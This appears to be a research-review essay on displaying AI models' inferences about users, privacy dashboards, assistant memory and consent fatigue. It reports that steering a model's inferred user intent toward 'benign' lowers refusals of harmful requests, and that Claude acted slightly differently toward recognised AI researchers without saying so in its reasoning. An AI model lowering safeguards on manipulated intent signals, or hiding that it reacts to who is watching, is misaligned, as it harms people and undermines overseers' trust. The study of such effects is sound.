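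Holmov and colleagues therefore used a different target, the model's own guesses about the user. They took about 58,000 real chats and adversarial prompts and asked each of three models multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes from income to intent. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. To test the compression, they inserted the numbers into a second copy of the model, without the conversation, and asked it the same questions. The copy could match the original's answers only if the numbers carried the original's picture of the user. Probes on the compressed numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. These scores measure agreement with the model's guesses, which is the right target for finding its wrong assumptions. However, the guesses may depend on how the researchers asked the questions.

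Accuracy about the actual person can be much lower. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma to predict the demographic groups of users in the Community Alignment Dataset. The probes beat simple baselines for most attributes in the model's later layers, but their macro-F1 scores generally stayed below 0.3.

When a conversation reveals little about the user, the model's picture of them seems to stay close to a default. In the three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the average user came out as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and harmless. The models were highly confident only that the user was harmless. A male default might help explain why TalkTuner was less accurate for women, though that was an older model and nobody has tested the connection.

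Holmov and colleagues also ran the controls that TalkTuner's steering test lacked. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the compressed numbers changed the model's inference about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. When they gave the model harmful requests and shifted its picture of the user's intent from adversarial to benign, refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Shifting its picture of the user's gender had about the same effect as a random push. This is good evidence that the model has something like a judgment of the user's intentions and relies on it.

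The same experiments show two problems with letting users correct the display. Changing one attribute also changed the model's estimates of the other twelve, by 37% on average, so a user who corrected her gender might unknowingly change her inferred income or education. And if users could edit the intent reading, anyone planning harm could set it to "benign" and get fewer refusals, so companies would have good reason not to let users control it.

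A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers signed prompts to a small Llama model with men's and women's names. Probes could read the gender of the name from the activations, but the names had no effect on the answers. Writing styles associated with men or women did affect the answers. A label based on the signature would describe the activations correctly, but it would mislead a user who blamed the name's gender for a poor answer.

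All of these experiments used open models, most of them fairly small. For a large commercial model, the best evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose written descriptions of Claude's activations mention user traits such as gender and occupation when the context implies them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages entirely in English, and the descriptions suggested that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the behavior to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in other languages. A user might have noticed the wrong assumption, but only the company could have found and fixed its cause.

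These descriptions are not ready to show to users. They sometimes include false details, such as naming a king when the text mentions only his dynasty, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Anthropic used the descriptions to audit its models before release.

Users could not fill this gap by reading the model's visible reasoning. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the account holder's email address in what the model reads. Claude behaved slightly differently with well-known AI researchers. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude stated 5 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said. Its reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in only 118 of 14,066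 trials. The effects are small and concern famous people, but they show that a current commercial model can react to who is asking without revealing this in the text.

### A display of the chatbot's own traits

The largest test of such displays with ordinary users covered the other half of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal, showing the system's model of itself. Karny and colleagues displayed six traits of a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), romantic tone, sophistication and roboticness. They recruited 246 people in the United States through an online panel. Each person had two 10-minute conversations, one with a standard assistant and one with a character willing to role-play, in varying order.

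Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people again saw no display, 85 saw a static chart computed from the chatbot's starting instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, along with a history of each trait. Participants rated the six traits before and after chatting. The researchers measured the gap between these ratings and the scores computed from the activations, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

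Without a display, the typical error was 0.6 to 0.7, and it grew after people talked to the chatbot. For the standard assistant, for example, it rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The displays reduced the error in the second conversation. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. Negative values mean smaller errors.

| Rating and the score it was compared with | Either display against none | Updating display against static |
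|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, with the starting score | −0.49 | not reported |
| After the chat, with the starting score | −0.34 | no significant difference |
| After the chat, with the final score | −0.35 | no significant difference |
| After the chat, with the average score (main measure) | −0.36 | −0.32 |

An effect of −0.36 is modest. If errors followed a bell curve, about 64% of people with a display would do better than the average person without one. On the main measure, the displays mainly helped people talking to the role-playing character, whose scores changed more. The advantage of the updating display is less certain, because it appeared on only one of three measures after the chat (p = 0.037) and the researchers had not preregistered their predictions.

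People without a display also became more confident, although their accuracy had not improved. On seven-point scales, their rating of their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 and their trust in it by 0.27. The groups with displays showed no such increase, which Karny and colleagues take as a sign that the displays tempered overconfidence. They may be right, but they compared each group with its own earlier ratings, which is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly.

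The larger problem is that the researchers graded participants against the same scores the display showed. After the chat, they asked people to "rate the activation level" of each trait, and two of the three groups had been looking at a chart of activation levels. If the chart had shown invented numbers and the researchers had graded people against those, the groups with a chart would probably have done better too. The study shows that ordinary people can read such a display and remember its contents, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood the chatbot better.

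Karny and colleagues reply that participants were not just copying an answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one turn at a time. This is partly convincing for the updating display, where matching the average score meant combining many readings. But participants could still do that just by reading the display. The instructions also did not say which part of the conversation to judge. A stronger test would compare participants' ratings with those of independent judges who had read the conversation without seeing the scores, or ask participants to predict what the chatbot would do next.

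The researchers checked the scores separately by instructing the chatbot to show each trait at ten different levels. The scores followed those levels closely (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). This supports the claim that the scores track how the chatbot has been told to behave. It is weaker evidence about a particular reply, because the software takes its reading at the end of the user's message, before the chatbot starts to reply.

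One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator, ignored the updating chart and judged the chatbot by its replies. The participant called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a large error. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The study can't establish whether the chatbot was internally less empathetic than its replies suggested or the score missed what people mean by empathy.

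Some trait scores on the display barely changed, even when messages were designed to bring out the trait. Messages designed to bring out empathy in the standard assistant raised its empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The assistant may not have flattered the user, or the score may have failed to detect the flattery. Users would need to know which explanation is correct before relying on the chart to warn them about flattery.

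### What a user could check

If TalkTuner labels a woman as male, she can tell that the label is wrong, but not whether the model represents her as male or the probe has misread the model. The two errors need different fixes. Her best clue is whether the model's answers reflect the same mistake, as they did for the man who kept getting suggestions for dresses.

A user can also change the label and ask again. This was the most useful thing TalkTuner's participants did, because it let them see directly how an assumption affected the answers. But a chatbot's answers usually vary between attempts, so she would need several under each setting before attributing a difference to the label. Even then, changing one attribute may have changed others that the display doesn't show.

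The woman in the earlier example can't tell what the display leaves out. The researchers choose the attributes in advance, and TalkTuner has four: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. If a model treated her as someone with epilepsy, TalkTuner might show all four correctly but would show nothing about her health. She also couldn't detect tampering. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer, and she can't check that reading from her own knowledge.

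*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious display, Latent Mirror, that would address some of these gaps. In the paper's example, a user asks why the assistant keeps steering her toward low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. The display suggests that the model has inferred a chronic illness and shows her the source, a passage where she once mentioned a symptom in passing. She could then suppress the inference and compare the answers. Seeing the source, she could judge the inference much as she would judge a saved note, and she would not need to guess in advance which attribute to look for.

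Latent Mirror is a thought experiment that nobody has built. It would need methods that reliably find unexpected inferences, and current methods still produce false details. It would also draw on months of a person's interactions, and Huang and colleagues warn that a company could use the same detailed picture of that person to target advertising or tailor persuasive messages.

No mainstream assistant offers its users even a simple view of this kind. Huang and colleagues list 11 existing tools for examining or changing the insides of AI models and classify only three as suitable for lay users: TalkTuner, the display that Karny and colleagues tested, and an earlier static version of that display. All three are research prototypes. Outsiders can't add such a display to ChatGPT or Claude because it needs access to the model's activations, which only the companies have.

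## What people do when they open a privacy dashboard

Companies have shown ordinary users their stored data for many years, but not activations. Researchers call a page that shows this data and offers controls over it a privacy dashboard. Google's My Activity, a well-known example that opened in 2016, lists a person's searches, YouTube videos, map use and other activity, and lets them delete entries or stop Google from saving new ones. People have much the same task on an assistant's memory page, so their use of older dashboards is a good guide to how they might use it.

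### How many people use these pages

According to Google's *CCPA Transparency Report*, named after California's consumer privacy law, over 15 million people in the United States deleted some of their data through My Activity in 2020, and over 3 million downloaded a copy. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that Google had about 271 million monthly visitors in the country that December. On that estimate, roughly 5.5% of them deleted something during the year and about 1% downloaded a copy. The share of account holders who opened the page was probably higher, since some visitors have no Google account and some people look without deleting anything. Google received only 516 requests through the formal legal route, from Californians who contacted it to find out what it held about them.

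Google's later figures count requests rather than people. Google's *Data access and deletion Transparency Report* lists about 60.6 million deletions through My Activity in 2023, and its *California Privacy Rights Report* lists 58.1 million in 2024. Google reports 60.9 million for 2025. One person can make many requests, so we can't tell from these totals how many people used the page, but there is no sign that use is growing.

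In the study by Farke and colleagues, 36% of the 153 participants said they had visited My Activity before, which suggests wider use than Google's count does. The two figures are compatible, because the 36% includes anyone who had visited since the page opened, whether or not they deleted anything. The participants had also all held a Google account for more than three years and used Search, Maps and YouTube, so they had more chances than most people to come across the page.

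For assistants, the evidence comes from much smaller groups. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users about personalization. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between conversations, but only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Six had no saved memories, either because they had turned memory off or because ChatGPT had not created any. More than a third of the accounts that Garimella analyzed had none either. Users without saved memories would find an empty list, although ChatGPT might still draw on their old chats.

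In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) watched 15 people try to remove something from an assistant's memory. All had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something they had told it. The researchers gave each person a fictional version of that situation in a test app with ordinary memory controls, and asked them to assume they did not want the information kept. Only three found the memory page without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. People might do better in an app they use every day, but these participants at least knew there was something to remove, unlike the woman with the note about epilepsy.

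### Less concern after a visit

Farke and colleagues also tested how visiting My Activity affects people. They first asked participants, all in the United States, how concerned they were about the amount of information Google collects and how often they benefited from it. Participants then explored their own page for two minutes, scrolling past about 100 entries on average, and answered questions about nine entries up to 18 months old. Finally, they answered the questions about concern and benefit again.

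A third of participants reacted with surprise, and 35% said the page held more than they had expected. Even so, 40% became less concerned, 45% gave the same rating as before, and only 15% became more concerned. Perceived benefit rose for 29% and fell for 10%.

When the researchers asked participants what they planned to do next, about 37% said they would change a setting in My Activity, another 37% said they would not, and the rest were unsure. The same share, 37%, planned to come back to review or delete entries, but only 26% planned to use Google's products differently. The abstract gives 25% as the share who would change a setting or their behavior, but the detailed results support that figure only for behavior. Participants stated these intentions at the end of a long survey about privacy, so the figures probably overstate what they went on to do. The researchers did not check later whether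 participants had made any changes.

Some participants found entries they wanted to remove. One noticed medical searches in the list and felt uncomfortable that Google had kept them. Another participant had no plans to return: "I have better things to do with my time, frankly." People whose concern had risen had about 12 times the odds of planning to use Google differently. This is a correlation, but if concern moves people to act, a page that lowers concern may also reduce the number who act.

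### Justified reassurance or comfort without protection

The drop in concern may have been reasonable. Someone who imagined that Google recorded everything they said near their phone might be relieved to find a list of searches for recipes and bus times. They would also have learned that they could delete entries or set Google to delete them automatically after a few months. Three quarters of the participants agreed that the page helped them understand what Google collects.

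However, visiting My Activity didn't change what Google collected or how it used the data. The page lists what a person did, but not what Google inferred from it or what could go wrong. One in five participants suspected that it didn't show everything. People may have felt safer because a page with controls existed, even if they never used them. Companies benefit from that feeling and encourage it. The Columbia Journalism Review counted five uses of the phrase "You're in control" in OpenAI's documentation about memory.

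The study doesn't show which reading is right, because it had no comparison group and participants saw more than the page. Before the final rating, they also read Google's explanations of why it collects the data and judged how appropriate those were, so some of the reassurance may have come from the explanations. Participants with many stored activities ended up about as concerned as those with few, after the researchers accounted for their initial ratings. This is weak evidence that people weren't responding to what they saw, since those with more on record might otherwise have ended up more worried. It is weak because the number of entries is a crude measure of how much they reveal, and the sample was too small to detect a modest difference.

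A better test would randomly assign people to see either their full record or a version without its most sensitive entries. If people respond to the contents, those who see the full record should be more concerned. If both groups relax equally, the comfort comes from having a dashboard, whatever it shows. The researchers could also quiz people before and after on what the company collects and how it uses the data, since people who are reassured for good reason should answer better afterward. They could then check account logs from the following months to see whether people who wanted to delete something did so.

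### Linking the data to its use

Farke and colleagues suspected that My Activity reassures people because it shows the data without showing what the company does with it. They tested this in a second study, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2024). They showed 170 people up to nine of their own Google activities and asked which advertising interests Google had probably inferred from each. For example, Google might infer that someone who watched *Star Wars* is interested in science fiction films. Participants rated their concern before and after this task.

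The researchers then showed participants the interests that Google had actually assigned to them, for at least 30 seconds, and asked a third time how concerned they were. Only 133 people took part in this stage, because the other 37 (22% of the sample) had turned off personalized advertising. That figure reflects their account settings rather than their memory of using a control. The researchers did not ask why they had turned it off.

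| What participants had just done | People | Less concerned | Same | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored My Activity (2021 study) | 153 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Guessed interests from their own activities (2024 study) | 170 | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Viewed the interests Google had assigned (2024 study) | 133 | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The last row compares concern with the rating given just after the guessing task.

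On average, people were about as concerned after guessing how Google might use their data as they were before. This fits the idea that My Activity reassures people partly because it leaves out how Google uses the data. But the two studies differed in other ways. Participants in the second study saw a few activities that the researchers had selected, and never explored the My Activity page with its delete buttons. They also watched a short Google video about advertising settings before guessing. To isolate the effect of guessing, the researchers would have needed a group that viewed the same activities without doing it.

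Seeing the interests Google had actually inferred then reassured people much as My Activity had. Participants had often guessed something specific, such as "Minecraft" or "Taylor Swift Red", while Google's labels tended to be broad, such as "sports". Farke and colleagues call this the generic paradox. Each label looks harmless, but the typical participant had 180 of them, and together they could describe a person in detail. The researchers argue that a dashboard should show what such combinations reveal, but they did not test one that does.

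Mistakes also reassured some participants. Twenty-one said they were unconcerned because the dashboard had their interests wrong, and one wrote, "Because a lot is so wrong it doesn't matter." That response is sensible when a mistake leads to an irrelevant advertisement, but it would be a poor one to an assistant's memory, where a mistaken note could change the answer to a medical or legal question.

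### Judging what advertisers inferred

About half of the 133 participants (65) rated the interests Google had inferred about them as moderately or extremely accurate. Another 50 chose "somewhat accurate", and 18 chose a lower rating. In their comments, 54 people mentioned incorrect interests. Some traced these to one-off searches or searches they had made for someone else, and others said they were out of date.

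Farke and colleagues review earlier studies with very different results. Bashir and colleagues had people review their profiles from Google, Facebook and two other companies, and the participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the listed topics. Reitinger and colleagues tracked Google's interests over time and found them accurate and often specific to the individual. Differences in the questions asked may explain part of this gap. Someone who once bought a bread maker might call "bread makers" accurate without being strongly interested in them. Accuracy rates for such pages therefore mean little unless the exact question is reported.

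People find it harder to tell where an inference came from. In the guessing task, participants applied 2,615 labels, of which only 700 (27%) were among the interests Google listed for them. This somewhat understates their ability, because people could invent labels that Google doesn't use, and Google might have dropped an interest based on an old search. But some participants also found interests on Google's page that they couldn't connect to anything they had done. Bashir and colleagues found that browsing history explained only a small share of the interests in people's profiles. Sabir and colleagues found that just scrolling through a Facebook page could produce an interest, and that Facebook's explanations were often too general or misleading.

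An interest page can also omit information that affects which ads a person sees. Datta and colleagues found that visiting certain websites could change the ads a person saw without changing the interests Google listed. A user could therefore check every entry, find nothing wrong and still get ads based on something the page did not show. Similarly, an assistant can use facts that are missing from its memory page.

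Seeing inferences can also prompt people to act. Weinshel and colleagues built a browser extension that showed people what trackers could infer from their browsing. After using it, people understood tracking better and were more likely to take action. Their reactions may have differed from those to Google's page because independent researchers designed the extension to reveal tracking, whereas Google designed its page for its own customers. Farke and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study by Herder and van Maaren, which found that removing inferred data from a dashboard increased trust and lowered perceived risk. A company that wants its users' trust thus has a reason to leave out inferences, the entries that most need checking.

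### Looking at an assistant's memory

Studies of assistant memory are newer and smaller, and most rely on interviews. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users and found that most were unpleasantly surprised by what it remembered about them. They wanted to see more of what it remembered and have more control over it. One likely reason for the surprise is that people rarely ask the assistant to save these memories, a pattern that *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) confirmed in another 7,051 memory updates.

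Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found a milder reaction to conclusions that users had never stated. They built a tool that extracted facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history, used a language model to draw inferences from those facts, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that her fever has come back, and the tool infers that she may have an ongoing health problem.

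Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their own results for about 15 minutes. Each then rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool picked the other half as especially sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and gave an average comfort score of 4 out of 5. They reported much more interest (4.3) than upset (1.7). Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. A model could draw these inferences, but they may differ from what ChatGPT had concluded or stored. People willing to load their entire chat history into a research tool may also be unusually relaxed about privacy.

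People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort score of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. When the tool inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she objected mainly because she had not realized that her conversations could reveal it. Fifteen participants raised similar concerns about how the system could know something. Links to the original messages help explain where an inference came from, which users of Google's interest page had to guess.

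Errors had a different effect here than on Google's advertising page. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate, but with 15 of the 166 they rated as accurate. One participant had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request. A mistaken claim about someone's character or circumstances may feel more personal than a mistaken claim that they are interested in bread makers. If this result holds in larger groups, people may be more motivated to correct an assistant's inferences about them than an advertiser's.

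Participants wanted to fix or remove false inferences, but they also wanted to restrict the use of some true ones, so correction would solve only part of the problem. They judged 23 of the accurate inferences unnecessary for the system to have. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters. Similarly, participants in *Biased or Personalized?* liked ChatGPT to remember a software project but were less comfortable when personal details carried over into unrelated conversations. Deleting a detail is an imprecise fix because it also removes the detail from conversations where it helps.

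People's comfort with an inference also depended on who would use it. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that take actions on the user's behalf. Users can't judge this from a page that lists what the assistant remembers but not who can use it.

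There is little direct evidence on whether displaying an assistant's memory does more to make people trust the assistant than to make them check what it has stored. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy* (2025). People rated a chatbot lower when it had a memory they could not see, and higher when it displayed the memory. This suggests that displaying a memory can improve people's opinion of a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they checked the entries. Researchers could compare the two effects by planting errors in a displayed memory and measuring both the change in trust and the number of errors people report.

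People may also reveal more as they grow comfortable. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports interviews with 15 users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Some felt more in control of how the companion saw them, and some apps let users remove what it remembers. Many also shared more personal information as they grew comfortable, and one said it was easier to "share, or even overshare, especially by mistake". The companions' humanlike manner probably contributed, and interviews can't separate its effect from that of the memory controls. But if the controls do make people more open, they also give people more material to check.

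## How repeated consent requests and warnings lose attention

People have to remember that a privacy dashboard exists before they can use it. A company can avoid relying on their memory by interrupting them when there is something to check, as ChatGPT does with its "Memory updated" notice. A notice just after the woman in the example mentioned her hospital appointment would give her a good chance to catch the note about epilepsy. But she has probably dismissed thousands of cookie banners, security warnings and pop-ups without reading them, and she may treat this notice the same way.

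Regulators and researchers often blame consent fatigue, in which people agree without reading because there are too many requests or they take too much effort to consider. Requests go unread for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Reading a request may take more time than it seems worth, and shorter or fewer requests would help with that. The design may steer people toward one answer, which calls for different buttons or defaults. Or people may have seen the request so often that they have stopped noticing it. This is called habituation, and it calls for longer gaps between requests or a change in their appearance.

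The causes also produce different results in experiments. If the problem is the time requests take, people will skip even the first one they see, and more will read a shorter one. If the problem is design, moving a button will change people's answers even when the text stays the same. If the problem is habituation, people will read the first request but ignore the twentieth. In practice the causes overlap. For example, hiding a "reject" button steers people partly by making refusal take longer.

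### How long it would take to read everything

For years, regulators in the United States hoped that people would read websites' privacy policies and favor the sites with better practices. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how much time this would take if a person read the policy of every site they visited once a year:

hours per year = (words per policy ÷ words read per minute) × sites visited per year ÷ 60

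The median privacy policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would have taken about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

The number of sites is the least certain part of the calculation. Nielsen, a research company, had counted the sites that the average person visited in a month, but McDonald and Cranor knew of no count for a whole year. They multiplied the monthly figures by 12 and reduced them by 26% to 34% for repeat visits, based on how much people's browsing overlapped from week to week. The overlap is probably larger over 12 months, so the number of different sites may have been lower. Some sites also share a policy,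 which would reduce the reading time, but legal language takes longer to read than ordinary text. The paper gives a range of 181 to 304 hours a year, though the 201 hours in its conclusion doesn't match its table. Half of the main estimate of 244 hours would still be 122 hours, or about three working weeks.

McDonald and Cranor also measured how long people took to look things up in a policy. Finding the company's street address took a median of four to eight minutes, depending on the policy. Answering five questions, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list, took 23 to 24 minutes for policies of about 2,500 words. That is more than twice as long as reading the policy from start to finish, so people spend much of the time working out what the text means in practice.

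On these figures, ignoring privacy policies is a reasonable choice, and the legal scholar Daniel Solove has used the number of such decisions to argue against privacy self-management. Cookie banners, which ask for permission to store tracking data in a visitor's browser, can be just as demanding. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined banners on 680 popular websites in the United Kingdom. Banners that listed the outside companies that would receive data named a median of 315. Sites that described these companies used 7,985 words on average, which would take about 32 minutes to read.

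### How cookie banners steer the answer

Most people spend a few seconds on a cookie banner, so its layout can matter more than its text. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested this on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. They varied the banner's position in one experiment and the choices it offered in another, and each visitor saw one version.

| Change to the banner | What the researchers counted | Without the change | With the change |
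|---|---|---|---|
| Moving it from a bar at the top to a box at the bottom left | Visitors who clicked anything on it | 2.9% | 37.1% |
| Highlighting the "accept" button, with no "decline" button available | Mobile visitors who accepted | 39.2% | 50.8% |
| Ticking all the boxes in advance | Mobile visitors who accepted everything | under 0.1% | about 30% |

The box at the bottom left probably got more clicks because it covered the text people were trying to read. In a short survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them. Sixteen thought the website would not work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit and 11 wanted to protect their privacy (they could give several reasons). Fewer than 1% of the visitors invited took part, so these numbers only illustrate the range of motives. Visitors who answered a simple banner typically did so within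 four or five seconds, enough time to read about 20 words.

The effect of ticking the boxes in advance is larger still among visitors who either accepted or declined everything. Of these visitors, 84% accepted when the boxes were ticked, compared with 0.2% when they were empty. Cookiebot, which supplies banners to websites, gave the researchers three million records from about 2,000 sites, and these showed a similar gap (99% against 6%). Cookiebot's customers chose their own designs, so their visitors may have differed in other ways, but the German experiment assigned the versions evenly.

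Most visitors kept whatever setting the banner started with, so their choices are weak evidence of what they wanted. The 99.8% figure for empty boxes therefore doesn't show that nearly all of those visitors wanted to refuse. The 16% who unticked every box are the exception, because they had to make an effort to refuse.

Nouwens and colleagues paid 40 people in the United States, mostly students, to install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. A pop-up appeared on about every fourth web page, to match how often people see real ones. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page of the pop-up raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes of the data collection or the companies involved on that first page lowered the rate by 8 to 20 points.

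In a study by Nouwens and colleagues, about 93% of participants' interactions stayed on the first page of the consent pop-up, and only 17 of 1,280 answers (1.3%) gave consent to a specific selection of purposes or companies. The researchers conclude that anything a user has to click or scroll to reach "might as well not exist". People ignored banners more often than pop-ups that blocked the page until they answered, but when they did answer, they consented at about the same rate with either design. Participants had been told to answer according to their own preferences, so people outside a study probably pay even less attention.

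### What European law requires, and how it may change

European law forbids several of these designs. The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads data on a visitor's device, unless the service strictly needs that data. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A box that the website has ticked in advance doesn't count as consent.

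Many websites did not follow these rules. Only 11.8% of the 680 sites that Nouwens and colleagues checked in September 2019 met three minimum conditions: visitors had to take some action to consent, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. Half of the sites had no "reject all" button. Practice may have improved since then, but the study shows that a ban on steering has little effect without enforcement.

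In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to limit consent fatigue. Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* explains that websites would have had to let people refuse with one click and then wait six months before asking again. They would also have had to obey a preference that users had set once in their browser. Germany has had rules for a similar scheme since early 2025, but websites there are free to ignore it.

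The browser setting could have reduced all three problems. A person deciding once for all websites might think the decision worth several minutes, would not face a layout designed by each site, and would see far fewer requests. But browser makers would have controlled the wording and the default, which the cookie experiments suggest would give them considerable influence over what people choose. According to Euronews (2026), critics of the plan warned that it would create new gatekeepers of this kind and raise advertising costs for European businesses.

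EU governments have since rejected the browser setting. In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, Dachwitz (2026) reported in June that the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, planned to delete the setting after intensive lobbying. On 21 October, the Council agreed a negotiating position that deletes it (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The position keeps the ePrivacy rules but exempts six purposes from consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring ads chosen only to match the page. After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again.

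According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany and France had opposed the browser setting because they feared it would harm Europe's economy. Germany, which considered a three-month wait long enough, still voted against the final position, along with Austria and Estonia. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.

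The Council's version would probably remove some banners, but Rudl notes that it would also make some tracking easier. After someone refused, each website could still ask them for consent up to three times a year.

These cookie rules cover what a website stores on a person's device, so they would not cover notes that an AI company keeps on its own servers. The Council's text relies less on consent for AI. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking people to agree. People would see fewer requests and keep a right to object, but they would have to find out for themselves that their data was being used.

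### Why repeated warnings fade

A short and fairly designed request can still fail if people have seen it too often. When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a mental model of it. The brain responds less to later warnings that match the model, because it relies on the model instead of examining them again. This happens automatically, so a person can stop noticing a warning without deciding that it is unimportant.

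Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how people's attention to repeated security warnings changed over a five-day working week. Participants viewed the warnings in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, while a camera followed their eye movements. When people see the same image again, their brain activity usually weakens and their eyes stop at fewer points on it. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly between days, when participants saw no warnings.

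*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-day experiment with warnings that changed their appearance each time. Participants habituated much less to these than to warnings that stayed the same, and the difference lasted all week. An earlier study by the same group had tried 12 variations, and the four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle and making it zoom in.

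This result helps to separate habituation from a deliberate choice to skip warnings because reading them takes effort. A red background doesn't make a warning shorter or add information about the danger, so someone who had decided the warning wasn't worth reading would have little reason to reconsider. If changing the color restores people's attention, at least part of the problem must be that they had stopped noticing the warning.

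The 2018 paper also includes a three-week experiment on people's own mobile devices, because brain scans don't show whether people act on a warning. When participants installed apps, they saw privacy warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings changed appearance. At the end, nearly 80% of that group were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design every time, according to *Tuning out security warnings*, Temple University's article about the research. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people eventually get used to changing warnings too.

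Habituation can also make people miss a change in a message's text. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of its previous level. Participants in these online experiments saw far more messages in a short time than people normally do, but habituation may also help explain why people catch fewer dangerous actions late in a session with an AI agent.

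People can even become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (*The Fog of Warnings*, 2019) repeatedly showed people an ordinary notification unrelated to security, then a single security warning. The repeated notifications made people pay less attention to the warning and made them less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike, which suggests that general tiredness was not the cause. A 2025 journal article with the same main title reports two field experiments and an fMRI study. It found that the effect was weaker when security warnings had a distinct look or people had to respond to them in a different way.

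This spread of inattention from one message to another is a problem for the EU's four-month wait. A long break from one website's banner should help people notice it again, but in the meantime they will have seen similar banners on dozens of other sites.

### Warnings that people heeded

These findings might suggest that warnings are nearly useless, a view once common among security experts. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this view with records of more than 25 million warnings shown during normal use of the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Some were about malware (harmful software) or phishing (fake websites that steal passwords). Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm that a connection was secure.

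| Warning | Share of warnings that people clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | about 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | about 25% |
| Firefox, SSL | about 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

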